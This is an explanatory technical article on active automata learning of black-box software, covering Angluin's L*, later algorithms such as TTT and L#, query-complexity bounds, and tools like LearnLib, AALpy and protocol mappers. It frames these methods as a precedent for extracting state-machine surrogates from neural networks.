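# Active automata learning of black-box software as a precedent for extracting models from neural networks

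## The problem and the basic learning loop

Active automata learning is a family of methods for inferring a state machine from a program by sending it inputs and recording its outputs, without needing its code. The theory goes back to the 1950s, and since about 1999 researchers have applied it to real software such as network protocols, bank cards and embedded controllers. Engineers can run these systems but cannot easily understand them, because the code may belong to another company or the people who wrote it may have left long ago. With a small model that has the same behaviour, engineers can read the model, search it for faults or compare it with a specification, which is often impractical with the original system.

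Predicting what a trained neural network will do is a similar problem. The network's owner can inspect every number in it, which isn't possible with a bank card, but the numbers alone give little idea of how the network will treat a given input. One response is to build a simpler model that behaves like the network and study that instead. In both cases, the simpler model's usefulness depends on whether it agrees with the original on inputs nobody has tried. Automata learning researchers have defined this question precisely and worked on it for several decades, though most of their answers are partial.

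### State machines and equivalence

A finite state machine has a fixed number of internal conditions, called states. It starts in one of them, and each input symbol either moves it to another state or leaves it there. The *input alphabet* is the finite set of symbols that can occur in an input sequence. These might be coins and button presses for a vending machine, or message types for a network protocol.

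A *Mealy machine* gives one output for each input, and the output can depend on both the current state and the input. A *Moore machine* attaches the output to the state, so it gives the same output whenever it is in that state. A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) accepts an input sequence if the sequence leaves it in a state marked as accepting, and rejects the sequence otherwise. A DFA is in effect a Moore machine with two outputs, yes and no. "Deterministic" means that the same input in the same state always has the same effect.

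Vaandrager (2017), in *Model Learning*, defines a Mealy machine formally as a tuple $M = (I, O, Q, q_0, \delta, \lambda)$. Here $I$ is the input alphabet, $O$ the finite set of outputs, $Q$ the finite set of states and $q_0$ the initial state. The transition function $\delta(q, i)$ gives the state that the machine enters when it receives input $i$ in state $q$, and $\lambda(q, i)$ gives the output it produces on the way. His example has inputs *a* and *b*, outputs A, B and C, and three states:

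| State | Input *a* | Input *b* |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (initial) | output A, stay in $q_0$ | output B, go to $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | output A, go to $q_0$ | output B, go to $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | output C, go to $q_1$ | output B, stay in $q_2$ |

The machine is a counter from 0 to 2. Input *b* raises the count, input *a* lowers it, and the machine outputs C only when it receives *a* while the count is 2.

We write $A_M(\sigma)$ for the sequence of outputs that $M$ gives when it starts in $q_0$ and receives the input sequence $\sigma$. Two machines $M$ and $N$ are *equivalent* if $A_M(\sigma) = A_N(\sigma)$ for every $\sigma$, and a sequence on which they differ *distinguishes* them. Equivalence requires agreement on infinitely many input sequences, but it depends only on inputs and outputs. If we added a duplicate of $q_2$ to the counter and redirected some of the arrows into $q_2$ to the duplicate,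 no experiment from outside would reveal the change. A learner that observes only behaviour can therefore recover a machine only up to equivalence, and even a perfect model does not show how the original produces its outputs.

### The learner and the teacher

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced the setting the field still uses. A regular set is exactly the set of sequences that some DFA accepts. In Angluin's setting, a learner that initially knows only the alphabet asks two kinds of question of a teacher that knows the target machine.

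In a *membership query*, the learner asks what the system outputs on one input sequence. The name comes from DFAs, where the question is whether the sequence belongs to the accepted set; for Mealy machines, some papers prefer "output query". In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine, its current *hypothesis*, and asks whether it agrees with the system on every input sequence. The teacher either confirms this or returns a *counterexample*, an input sequence on which the hypothesis and the system give different outputs. Angluin called a teacher who can answer both kinds of query "minimally adequate". The follow-up paper *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) assumes that the choice of counterexample is arbitrary, so a learning method has to succeed whichever one the teacher returns.

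Vaandrager traces a run of Angluin's algorithm, L*, with the three-state counter as the unknown machine. The learner begins with membership queries on six short sequences: *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. Every *a* produces A and every *b* produces B, so the first hypothesis is a machine with a single state. The learner submits it as an equivalence query, and the teacher replies with the counterexample *bba*, for which the hypothesis predicts BBA but the real machine gives BBC. So *a* has a different effect after *bb* than at the start, and one state is too few. Further membership queries show that the machine is in yet another state after a single *b*: from there the inputs *ba* end in the output C, whereas from the start they end in A. The learner now proposes a machine with three states, and the teacher confirms it.

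Casual testing could easily miss the error in the first hypothesis. The hypothesis predicted the right outputs for every sequence of one or two inputs, and it failed on only one of the eight sequences of three inputs, *bba*.

A learner may go through several rounds, adding states to its hypothesis, before any of its predictions improve. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* include a run on a DFA that accepts a sequence of *a*s and *b*s when the number of *b*s leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything, so the teacher returns *bbb* as a counterexample. The second hypothesis has two states but still rejects everything, so the teacher can return *bbb* again. The third hypothesis has four states and is exactly right.

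The loop ends because each counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state, and its hypothesis never has more states than the smallest correct machine. Angluin showed in 1987 that, for DFAs, the running time is polynomial in the number of states of that smallest machine and the length of the longest counterexample the teacher returns. The length matters because the teacher is free to choose any counterexample and may pick very long ones.

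### What real software can and cannot answer

To put a membership query to a program, the tester resets it to its initial state, feeds it the input sequence and records the outputs. This requires a reliable way to reset the program and the ability to produce the inputs, and producing them can be difficult. In Angluin's example, an expert could classify X-rays of possible tumours, but the learner would have to generate realistic X-rays with exactly the features each query requires.

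Running a program can't answer an equivalence query, because each run gives the outputs for one input sequence and the query is about all sequences. Asking a person who knows the system doesn't help much either. Angluin remarked that it may be unreasonable to expect a domain expert to answer such questions correctly. The learner can't make up for the missing answers with more membership queries, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers (University of Warsaw lecture notes).

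A machine that behaves like a combination lock shows how much the learner loses without counterexamples. Suppose a DFA with $n + 2$ states over the symbols 0 and 1 accepts exactly one sequence, of length $n$. A membership query on a wrong combination rules out only that combination. Angluin considered a teacher who answers membership queries and says whether a hypothesis is right, but gives no counterexample when it is wrong. She proved that any learner guaranteed to identify the machine then needs at least $2^n - 1$ queries in the worst case. For a combination of 20 digits, that is over a million queries to learn 22 states. If the teacher does give counterexamples, the learner can propose a machine that rejects everything, and the teacher must immediately reveal the combination, since the two machines differ on no other sequence.

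The efficiency of L* therefore depends heavily on the teacher, who searches for counterexamples. When software takes the teacher's place, a testing tool does this search in practice. In *conformance testing*, the tool uses the hypothesis to choose a finite set of test sequences and runs them on the real system. Any difference between the system's outputs and those the hypothesis predicts gives the learner a counterexample. If the tool finds no difference, it reports that the hypothesis is correct, although a sequence it didn't test could still show otherwise. Vaandrager notes that one can never be sure a learned model is correct without assuming a limit on the number of states in the system.

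With this substitution, the learning loop alternates between two phases. *Introduction to Active Automata Learning from a Practical Perspective* calls them exploration, in which membership queries lead to a hypothesis, and testing, in which the tester compares the hypothesis with the system. Berg, Grinchtein and colleagues placed learning and conformance testing in a common framework, because both try to identify the structure of a black box from a limited set of observations. A conformance tester starts with a conjectured model and checks it, whereas a learner has to produce the model.

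*Model Learning*, a survey by Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), lists three assumptions behind Angluin's setting: a finite automaton can describe the system, the learner knows the alphabet and it stays fixed, and a teacher exists who knows the system. The last assumption is false for black-box software. The assumption of a finite automaton is a working guess, often a good one for protocols and controllers, because people tend to design them with states in mind.

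An alternative is *passive learning*, which builds a model from logs of past runs without sending the system any inputs. As Ali and colleagues note, behaviour missing from the logs leads to an erroneous model, and the learner cannot query the system about it. An active learner can try inputs that ordinary users never send, but it learns only how the system responds to inputs from the alphabet somebody chose.

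### History and names

According to Vaandrager, Edward Moore first posed the problem of learning finite automata in 1956. Moore gave an exponential-time algorithm and proved that the problem is inherently exponential. In 1967 E. M. Gold introduced "identification in the limit", which, as Ali and colleagues explain, requires a learner to succeed in finite time but sets no bound on how long it takes. Angluin's polynomial result of 1987 doesn't contradict Moore's, because her learner receives counterexamples that a learner limited to experiments would have to find itself. Faster algorithms have appeared since, but the most efficient ones in use still follow her division between learner and teacher.

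For about a decade this was mainly a topic in learning theory. In 1999 Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis asked, in *Black Box Checking*, how to test whether an implementation of unknown structure satisfies given properties. They combined learning with two established techniques, conformance testing and *model checking*, which automatically verifies properties of a known state machine. Vaandrager credits Peled and his co-workers with observing that Angluin's setting can produce models of actual hardware and software, and names them and Bernhard Steffen's group as the pioneers who connected learning with formal verification.

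This work goes by many names, which makes the literature harder to search. Control theorists call it system identification, and computational linguists call it grammatical inference. Other papers use regular inference, regular extrapolation or active automata learning. Security researchers, who use the method to look for flaws in protocol implementations, call it protocol state fuzzing. Vaandrager prefers "model learning", by analogy with model checking, which analyses the kind of state machine that model learning produces.

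### Neural networks as systems under learning

A *recurrent neural network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it using the previous hidden state and the incoming symbol: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Training fixes the function $f$. After the last symbol, another function turns the hidden state into a score, and the network accepts or rejects the sequence depending on whether the score passes a threshold. The update has the same form as the transition function of a DFA, so recurrent networks are the obvious place to try automata learning. But the hidden state consists of real numbers and can take an enormous number of values, so a small finite machine may not describe what the network does.

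A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, holds a list of numbers for each position in the sequence instead of passing a single running state from symbol to symbol. Each layer revises these lists through attention, in which a position draws on other positions with weights that depend on their content. A final step can turn the result into a score for the whole sequence.

Either network, used as a classifier, takes a sequence of symbols and returns a label, as a DFA does, so the difference in design is not visible from outside. Either can therefore replace the program as the *system under learning*, which the learner queries and tries to model. A membership query is one run of the network on one sequence. An equivalence query is as infeasible as it is with software.

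The state machine learned this way is a *surrogate*, a simpler model used in place of the network to explain, check or predict its behaviour. A person might read a four-state surrogate to see what rule the network seems to follow. A model checker might prove that the surrogate never accepts a sequence containing some forbidden pattern. That result is certain for the surrogate, but it holds for the network only on sequences where the two agree. If the network makes an exception for one 20-symbol sequence, as the combination lock does, a surrogate without that exception will pass every test that omits the sequence.

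## How the learner builds a state machine from answers

### When two histories lead to the same state

The learner cannot observe which state a black-box system is in. It has only the *history*, the sequence of inputs it has sent since the last reset, so learning algorithms define states in terms of histories. Two histories lead to the same state if the system responds in the same way after either one, whatever inputs come next. In the three-state counter of the previous section, *bb* and *bbb* lead to the same state, since the count is 2 after both. The histories *b* and *bb* lead to different states, because a following *a* produces A after *b* and C after *bb*.

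The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) states for DFAs, makes this precise. Two sequences $u$ and $v$ are equivalent if, for every continuation $w$, the language contains both $uw$ and $vw$ or neither. The language is regular exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes, and those classes are then the states of the smallest DFA that accepts it. For a Mealy machine, $u$ and $v$ are equivalent if every $w$ produces the same outputs after $u$ as after $v$. The counter has infinitely many histories but only three classes, one for each value of the count.

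No learner can check this definition directly, because "every continuation" covers infinitely many sequences. A single continuation with different outputs proves that two histories lead to different states, but no finite number of continuations can prove that they lead to the same state. So every algorithm in the family treats two histories as leading to the same state until some continuation separates them. Fica and Otop describe L* as working with an approximation of the Myhill–Nerode relation that uses a finite set of test words instead of all continuations. The approximation improves as the learner adds test words.

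### The observation table

Angluin's L* keeps the system's answers in an *observation table*. Each row belongs to a history and each column to a continuation. Each entry is the last output the system gives when the learner sends that row's history followed by that column's continuation.

The table has a set $S$ of histories and a set $E$ of continuations. At the start, $S$ contains only the empty sequence $\varepsilon$, and $E$ contains the single inputs. The table has a row for every history in $S$ and every extension of those histories by one input. The histories in $S$ represent the states found so far, and the learner uses the extensions to work out where the transitions go. We write $row(u)$ for the entries in the row of $u$, and $row(u)(e)$ for the entry in column $e$ of that row.

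Before the learner can read a machine off the table, the table needs two properties:

- It is *closed* if the row of every one-input extension equals the row of some history in $S$. If a row has no match, a transition leads to a state that $S$ doesn't yet represent, so the learner adds that history to $S$.
- It is *consistent* if any two histories in $S$ with equal rows still have equal rows after both are extended by the same input. If input $i$ leads to rows that differ in column $e$, then the sequence $ie$ separates the two original histories, so the learner adds $ie$ as a column.

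Once the table is closed and consistent, the distinct rows of $S$ become the states, with $row(\varepsilon)$ as the initial state. The transition function is $\delta(row(u), i) = row(ui)$ and the output function is $\lambda(row(u), i) = row(u)(i)$. Closedness ensures that every transition leads to one of these states. Consistency ensures that the target is the same whichever history we use to represent the current state.

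### The counter in full

For the counter, the six initial queries fill this table:

| History | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ (in $S$) | A | B |
| *a* | A | B |
| *b* | A | B |

All three rows are equal, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, because $S$ contains only one history. The table yields the one-state hypothesis from the previous section, and the teacher rejects it with the counterexample *bba*.

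L* now adds the counterexample and all its beginnings, *b*, *bb* and *bba*, to $S$, and fills in the rows for their extensions. With the two original columns, the table is closed but not consistent. The histories $\varepsilon$ and *b* both have the row A, B. After one more *b* they become *b* and *bb*, and these differ in column *a*, where *b* has A and *bb* has C. So *ba* separates $\varepsilon$ from *b*, and the learner adds it as a third column. Vaandrager gives the resulting table, shown here with the state that each row stands for:

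| History | *a* | *b* | *ba* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ (in $S$) | A | B | A | $q_0$ |
| *b* (in $S$) | A | B | C | $q_1$ |
| *bb* (in $S$) | C | B | C | $q_2$ |
| *bba* (in $S$) | A | B | C | $q_1$ |
| *a* | A | B | A | $q_0$ |
| *ba* | A | B | A | $q_0$ |
| *bbb* | C | B | C | $q_2$ |
| *bbaa* | A | B | A | $q_0$ |
| *bbab* | C | B | C | $q_2$ |

The table has three distinct rows, so the machine has three states. To find where input *a* leads from $q_2$, we extend the history *bb* to *bba* and look up the row for *bba*, which belongs to $q_1$. The output of this transition is the entry for *bb* in column *a*, which is C. The other five transitions follow in the same way, and all six together make up the original counter.

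The finished table has 27 entries, and quite a few are redundant. The history *bba* leads to the state that *b* already represents, yet it has its own row and requires two more for its extensions. Every entry in column *b* is B, so the column doesn't distinguish any states. This redundancy hardly matters for a machine with three states, but it grows with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples. Most later algorithms differ from L* mainly in how they avoid it.

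### Shorter tables and trees

Long counterexamples are the first source of waste. Vaandrager notes that counterexamples found through testing can be extremely long and are rarely minimal. If one has 1,000 symbols, L* adds up to 1,000 histories to $S$, each with its extensions. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed in 1989 that adding one well-chosen suffix of the counterexample as a column is enough.

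They find the suffix by binary search. Suppose the counterexample has $m$ symbols and the hypothesis predicts the last output wrongly. The learner can cut the sequence after its first $i$ symbols and look up which state the hypothesis has reached. It then replaces those symbols with the history that represents this state in the table, sends the new sequence to the system and compares the last output with the hypothesis's prediction. For $i = 0$ the sequence is unchanged, so the two disagree. For $i = m - 1$ only one symbol of the original sequence remains, and the predicted output for it comes from the table, so the two agree. Somewhere in between, moving the cut by one symbol turns disagreement into agreement, and binary search finds such a place with about $\log_2 m$ queries, or ten for a counterexample of 1,000 symbols. There, two histories lead to the same state in the hypothesis, but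 the system responds differently to the remaining suffix after each of them, so this suffix separates them.

For the counter, the uncut sequence *bba* ends in C. If we cut after the first *b*, the one-state hypothesis is back in the state that $\varepsilon$ represents, so the learner replaces *b* with $\varepsilon$ and considers *ba*, which ends in A. The suffix *ba* therefore separates the history *b* from $\varepsilon$. The learner already knew both answers, so the analysis needs no new query. Adding the column *ba* to the first table makes the rows of *b* and $\varepsilon$ differ, so the table is no longer closed. The learner adds *b* to $S$, then *bb* for the same reason, and finishes with 7 rows instead of 9 and 21 entries instead of 27. It does not need to check consistency, because no two histories in $S$ have the same row.

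Even this smaller table has an entry for every combination of row and column. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced it with a *discrimination tree*, a decision tree with a test sequence at each branching point and a state at each leaf. To find which state a new history leads to, the learner starts at the top, sends the history followed by the test, and takes the branch for the output it receives, repeating this until it reaches a leaf. A tree for the counter could start with the test *a*. If the output is C, the history leads to $q_2$. If the output is A, the learner sends the history again followed by *ba*, and the new output shows whether the state is $q_0$ or $q_1$. Each history therefore needs one or two tests, whereas the table has three entries to fill for each history.

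Long counterexamples can still slow learning, because the suffixes taken from them may also be long, and the learner resends such a suffix each time it sorts a history past that point in the tree. *The TTT Algorithm*, by Isberner, Howar and Steffen, addresses this by storing only the part of a counterexample that separates states. If one input $x$ takes two states to successors that an existing test $v$ already separates, then $xv$ separates the two states, and the learner can discard a longer test. In the counter, *ba* is the existing test *a* with *b* in front. TTT reorganises its discrimination tree around such short tests, and its storage grows only linearly. It is named after its data structures, which *Tutorial* (Howar, Isberner and Steffen, 2014) describes as three trees. According to *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), an overview of the LearnLib software, two newer algorithms, L$^\lambda$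 and TTT$^\lambda$, generalise the same idea.

### L#: looking for differences

All the algorithms above refine an approximation of the Myhill–Nerode relation. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L#, which instead keeps track of proven differences. It stores all the answers in an *observation tree*, with one node for each history the learner has tried. Two nodes are *apart* if the tree contains a sequence of inputs, called a *witness*, to which the system responded differently from each node. Nodes that are not apart may or may not stand for the same state.

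The learner maintains a *basis*, a set of nodes that are all apart from one another, beginning with the root. The *frontier* consists of the nodes one input beyond the basis. Four rules govern what happens next:

- If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it must be a new state, and the learner moves it into the basis.
- If the learner has never tried some input from a basis node, it tries it.
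- If a frontier node could still be either of two basis nodes, the learner takes a witness that separates those two and sends it from the frontier node. Whatever the system answers, the frontier node will be apart from at least one of them.
- If no frontier node is a new state and the basis has all its transitions, the learner can build a hypothesis by redirecting each transition into the frontier to a matching basis node. It checks the hypothesis against the tree, which costs no queries, and then submits it as an equivalence query.

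The usual strategy is to leave the last rule until no other rule applies, because equivalence queries are expensive.

For the counter, the first two queries, *a* and *b*, produce the same one-state hypothesis as before. In the counterexample *bba*, the final *a* produces C at node *bb*, whereas *a* produces A at the root, so the two nodes are apart. Because *bb* lies beyond the frontier, the learner still has to find the wrong transition, and it uses the same binary search as Rivest and Schapire. It sends *ba* from the root and receives BA, but the counterexample has already shown BC for the same inputs from node *b*. Node *b* is therefore apart from the root, and the learner adds it to the basis. Node *bb* is now on the frontier and apart from both basis nodes, so the learner adds it too. After one more query, *bbb*, the frontier consists of *a*, *ba*, *bba* and *bbb*, and the learner needs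 at most two queries to match each of them to one of the three states.

L# saves more queries by letting each input depend on the outputs so far. Vaandrager and colleagues give an example with five basis states, in which the learner begins by sending *a* from the frontier node. One possible output identifies the state. The other two each leave two candidates, and the learner chooses its next input based on the output to decide between them. With fixed witnesses, it would need at least two separate queries. Such an experiment doesn't always exist. In the counter, if the learner sends *a* first, states $q_0$ and $q_1$ both produce A and end up in $q_0$, so no later input can separate them. If it sends *b* first, the same happens to $q_1$ and $q_2$.

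The tree also gives the learner more freedom in choosing its next query than a table with fixed rows and columns. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) applies L# to a setting where this freedom matters, because the teacher often replies "don't care" instead of giving a definite answer. Keeping every answer can take a lot of memory, however. Vaandrager and colleagues' prototype easily learned machines with hundreds of states, but it failed on an industrial controller with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

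### Why a wrong hypothesis is too simple

An L# hypothesis can be wrong, but it never has more states than the smallest correct machine. Each of its states is a basis node, and any two basis nodes are apart, which means an experiment has shown that the system is in a different state at each. Any machine that reproduces the recorded answers therefore needs at least as many states as the basis has nodes. A hypothesis that has passed the check against the tree reproduces those answers with exactly that many states, so it is a smallest machine that fits everything the learner has observed.

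Finding the smallest DFA is harder with data that somebody else collected. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find the smallest DFA that fits an arbitrary set of accepted and rejected sequences, or even guarantee one that is only polynomially larger. An active learner avoids this problem by choosing its own queries until the answers determine the number of states.

The same reasoning explains why each counterexample adds a state. Under the usual strategy, before the learner submits a hypothesis, it has shown that each frontier node is apart from every basis node except one, and has merged the frontier node with that one. Analyzing the counterexample shows that some frontier node is also apart from the basis node it was merged with, so it becomes a new basis node. This can happen at most $n - 1$ times, because the basis starts with one node. Vaandrager and colleagues also prove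 that the hypothesis is correct once the basis has $n$ nodes and the learner has explored all transitions and matched every frontier node. A wrong hypothesis submitted under this strategy therefore always has too few states.

So a learner can miss a distinction between states that the system makes, but it can't invent one. If a learned protocol model contains an unexpected state, an engineer can rerun the witness and watch the system behave differently. If the model contains no unexpected state, the system may still have one that no sequence sent so far has revealed. A machine that merges two states can also predict the wrong outputs for either of them. The one-state counter predicted an A that the system doesn't produce, and an oversimplified DFA can accept sequences that the system rejects or reject sequences that it accepts.

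All of this assumes that the answers are correct and repeatable. Once two nodes are apart, they stay apart however much the tree grows. One corrupted answer can therefore set apart two nodes that stand for the same state, and none of the four rules would correct the error.

### How many queries learning takes

Let $p$ be the number of input symbols, $n$ the number of states of the smallest correct machine and $m$ the length of the longest counterexample. L# needs at most $n - 1$ equivalence queries, not counting the last one, which the teacher answers with yes. The number of membership queries is

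$$O(pn^2 + n \log m),$$

which means that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. The first term comes from matching transitions to states. The machine has $pn$ transitions, and for each one the learner may have to rule out $n - 1$ states as the target. The second term comes from the binary searches, one for each of up to $n - 1$ counterexamples. Rivest and Schapire's version of L* and TTT have the same bound. If the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, as the University of Oxford lecture notes point out, the number of queries depends only on the size of the machine.

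Vaandrager and colleagues prove that L# finishes by defining a measure of progress that combines the size of the basis, the number of transitions explored from it and the number of basis–frontier pairs known to be apart. Every rule increases this measure, which can't exceed a limit of order $pn^2$. Wißmann, a co-inventor of L#, has since developed a general method for proving such upper bounds, with formal definitions of learner and teacher, and formalised it in the proof assistant Agda.

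In practice, L# needs far fewer queries than the quadratic term suggests. On models of real protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states, it used between $pn$ and $4pn$ membership queries, or roughly one to four for each transition. But the worst case leaves little room for a cleverer algorithm. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, construct a family of machines in which about half the states have transitions that could each lead to any of $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ targets. For a given transition, an unlucky learner has to try all the targets but one, unless a counterexample reveals the right one. They prove that any learner that receives no counterexamples needs at least

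$$(p-1) \cdot \lfloor n/2 \rfloor \cdot (\lceil n/2 \rceil - 1)$$

membership queries in the worst case. That is 810 queries for 20 states and 10 inputs. Each counterexample can save at most $\lceil n/2 \rceil - 1$ of them.

The limit on equivalence queries is also tight for L#. Kruger and colleagues describe machines in which every state except the initial one responds unusually to one input of its own. L# identifies states with the witnesses it already has, which never include the input that would reveal the next state. The learner therefore finds each new state only through a counterexample and goes through $n - 1$ wrong hypotheses.

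Better algorithms can't remove the quadratic term, so some researchers give the learner extra information. Fica and Otop let the user state rules that are clearly true of the system, for example that closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once. The learner then infers some answers without running the system. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) uses the fact that in many protocols most inputs lead to an error, after which every output is an error too. A learner given this information doesn't need to explore beyond the first error. When given details of which inputs cause errors, the paper's version of L# was orders of magnitude faster.

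### Counting the cost fairly

The number of membership queries is a poor measure of how much work learning takes. A query of 1,000 inputs takes much longer to run than a query of three, and one existing method can learn certain machines with a single enormous membership query and a few equivalence queries. Counting input symbols and the resets between queries gives a better measure. The count should also include the test sequences that stand in for equivalence queries, because an algorithm that submits more wrong hypotheses usually causes more testing.

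Vaandrager and colleagues measured both phases, running each algorithm 100 times on each model with the same randomised testing tool. These are the averages for a server implementation of the network protocol TCP in Windows 8, which has 38 states and 13 inputs:

| Algorithm | Equivalence queries | Inputs in learning | Inputs in testing | All inputs and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* with Rivest–Schapire | 11 | 88,538 | 140,818 | 242,395 |
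| TTT | 27 | 19,998 | 554,970 | 608,531 |
| L# | 23 | 27,849 | 506,861 | 566,214 |
| L# with adaptive inputs | 24 | 17,035 | 481,804 | 527,612 |

The old table-based method used less than half as many inputs in total as any of the other algorithms, although it used by far the most in the learning phase, more than four times as many as TTT. This is probably because its redundant table entries also serve as tests. They revealed some new states that the other algorithms found only through counterexamples, and the method submitted fewer than half as many hypotheses.

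This model is an extreme case. On most of the others the totals were close, probably because testing took most of the inputs whichever algorithm was used. For one client of GnuTLS, a library for encrypted connections, the adaptive version of L# sent about 1,100 inputs to learn 15 states and 2.2 million to test its hypotheses. Vaandrager reports an earlier comparison on many benchmarks in which TTT used on average 3.9 times fewer symbols than L* for learning and testing combined. Aichernig, Tappler and Wallner (2023) found in *Benchmarking Combinations of Learning and Testing Algorithms for Automata Learning* that the amount of testing required depends heavily on which techniques are used, so it makes little sense to rank learners without naming the tester. Even these totals can be too low. Kruger and colleagues mention in their paper on lower bounds that they typically skip the last equivalence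 query in experiments, because they already know that the final hypothesis is right. An engineer with an unknown system doesn't know this and has to run that round of testing too.

The same paper explores a way to learn without equivalence queries. In 23 of 46 models of real protocols and bank cards, a single input could separate any two states, and in more than two thirds of the models no pair needed more than two. If $h$ inputs always suffice, a learner that tries every sequence of $h + 1$ inputs from each state it finds will discover the whole machine, using at most $np^{h+1}$ membership queries. With $h = 2$, this method generally needed fewer queries than L# combined with a testing tool on the 33 models the researchers tried. But they consider the assumption unrealistic for most unknown systems, and the number of queries is usually prohibitive when $h$ is above 3. In the 20-digit combination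 lock of the previous section, only the complete combination separates the initial state from the state reached after a wrong digit, so the method would need $h = 20$ and more than 20 million queries.

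## Connecting the learner to real software: LearnLib, mappers and resets

The algorithms in the previous section send and receive sequences of symbols, but a Bluetooth chip takes radio packets, sometimes answers with several at once, and sometimes loses the connection halfway through a query. Somebody has to write the software that connects the two, and their choices affect what the learned model describes.

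### LearnLib and AALpy

Few people who use automata learning write their own learner. The standard tool is LearnLib, an open-source Java library from TU Dortmund University. According to its website, LearnLib builds on 20 years of research. In 2015 it won an award for research software at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025) report in *LearnLib: 10 years later* that most comparable tools were abandoned when their main researcher moved on. One had its last release in 2011 and another in 2016, and France Telecom used a third internally until 2014 without publishing it. The only other tool they know to be in active development is AALpy.

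LearnLib splits the learning process into parts that the user can replace separately. The *learner* runs an algorithm such as L*, TTT or L#. A *membership oracle* answers membership queries, and an *equivalence oracle* looks for counterexamples. A cache of earlier answers also answers membership queries, so the user can put it in front of another membership oracle without changing the learner.

Frohme and colleagues give an example for a program that can run in two copies at once. A parallel oracle divides each batch of queries between the copies. A cache in front of the oracle forwards only the queries it can't answer. The learner and the test generator both send their sequences through this cache. The equivalence oracle is a chain of two checks. The first compares the hypothesis with a list of critical runs the user prepared in advance. The second runs only if the hypothesis agrees with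 all of them, and generates test sequences systematically by the W-method (the subject of the next section). Testing usually takes most of the inputs, so it helps to find the easy counterexamples first.

The learner can use a counterexample from any source. In the same example, a monitor checks the program after deployment and passes any deviation from the model to the learner, which resumes from where it stopped. Such a counterexample may record days of operation, so the researchers chose TTT, which handles long counterexamples well.

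AALpy, from Graz University of Technology, is written in Python, the usual language of machine learning. It learns deterministic, nondeterministic and probabilistic versions of Mealy and Moore machines, and now also has a general framework for learning from logs (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025, *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*). Researchers have used it on communication protocols, in reinforcement learning and to analyse neural networks. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) uses AALpy's version of L* to show how few queries an active learner needs on a set of benchmark machines, compared with methods that depend on a training set.

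LearnLib requires the user to supply only the symbols and a way to access the system, but preparing these can take longer than everything else. Frohme and colleagues remark that defining the interface is sometimes the actual research. Vaandrager describes researchers who built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. For a network protocol, the user has to choose the input alphabet, translate symbols into messages and back, find a way to reset the system and decide how long to wait for an answer. The user can reuse much of this work for other implementations of the same protocol.

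### The mapper, step by step

A two-byte field in a message has 65,536 possible values, and a message may have several such fields. In 2017, Vaandrager put the practical limit for model learning at roughly 100 inputs. The learner therefore works with a small alphabet of abstract symbols, and a *mapper* translates between these symbols and real messages.

Pferscher and Aichernig (2022), in *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning*, used AALpy to learn how six chips handle Bluetooth Low Energy, a version of Bluetooth for devices with little power. Their alphabet for setting up a connection has nine symbols. One of them, `length_req`, stands for a request to agree on a maximum packet length. When it occurs in a query, the following happens:

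1. The mapper builds a real packet of the right type. The packet has fields to fill in, such as the maximum number of bytes, and the mapper mostly takes standard values from Scapy, a Python library for network packets.
2. A small radio device sends the packet to the chip and listens for answers. With most of the chips, it listens ten times, and up to ten more if nothing meaningful has arrived.
3. The chip may reply with several packets. The mapper reads their types and joins the type names, in alphabetical order, into one output symbol. If there was no reply, the symbol is `EMPTY`.
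4. The learner records this symbol as the output for `length_req`.

This translation loses information in both directions. The mapper never sends an absurd maximum length, so the learned model can't show how the chip would respond to one. If the chip replied with a wrong number in the right type of packet, the mapper would output the same symbol as for a correct reply. It also discards the order of the packets. More testing can't recover this information, because the test sequences go through the same mapper. Even a perfect equivalence oracle would confirm only that the model correctly describes the chip and the mapper together.

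A mapper often needs a memory too. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange random numbers and values calculated from them, and each checks that the other's values match. Standard or guessed values would fail this check. Pferscher and Aichernig's mapper therefore stores what the chip has sent, calculates the right replies and encrypts its messages once encryption is on. With a simpler mapper, the learned model would have contained no encrypted communication, although the chip supports it.

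Let $r$ be the contents of the mapper's memory and $q$ the state of the system. For an abstract input $x$, the mapper sends the system a concrete message $\gamma(r, x)$. When the system replies with $o$, the mapper returns the abstract output $\alpha(r, o)$. It also updates $r$ during this exchange. The learner therefore explores a machine whose states are pairs $(q, r)$. The previous section showed that a learner with correct answers never introduces a false distinction between states. Here that guarantee applies to the pairs, so two states in the model may differ in $r$ alone, with the same $q$.

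There are several ways to keep the alphabet small. For control systems, whose inputs are often numerical, *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems Through Combining Model-Based Testing* (2019) describes mappers that group ranges of values into single symbols. Vaandrager mentions merging inputs that usually occur in a fixed order into a single input. He also suggests learning with a few inputs first, then using the resulting models to find counterexamples when more are added. Pferscher and Aichernig split the protocol, learning connection and pairing separately because pairing caused many more unstable answers. Only the pairing request belongs to both alphabets, so a fault that appears only when, say, a length request arrives during pairing would be missing from both models.

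The type of model also limits what can be learned. Mealy machines do not represent time, so to model TCP implementations with them, Vaandrager and his co-workers had to leave out all behaviour that depends on timing, as well as the retransmission of lost packets.

### Resets and stored answers

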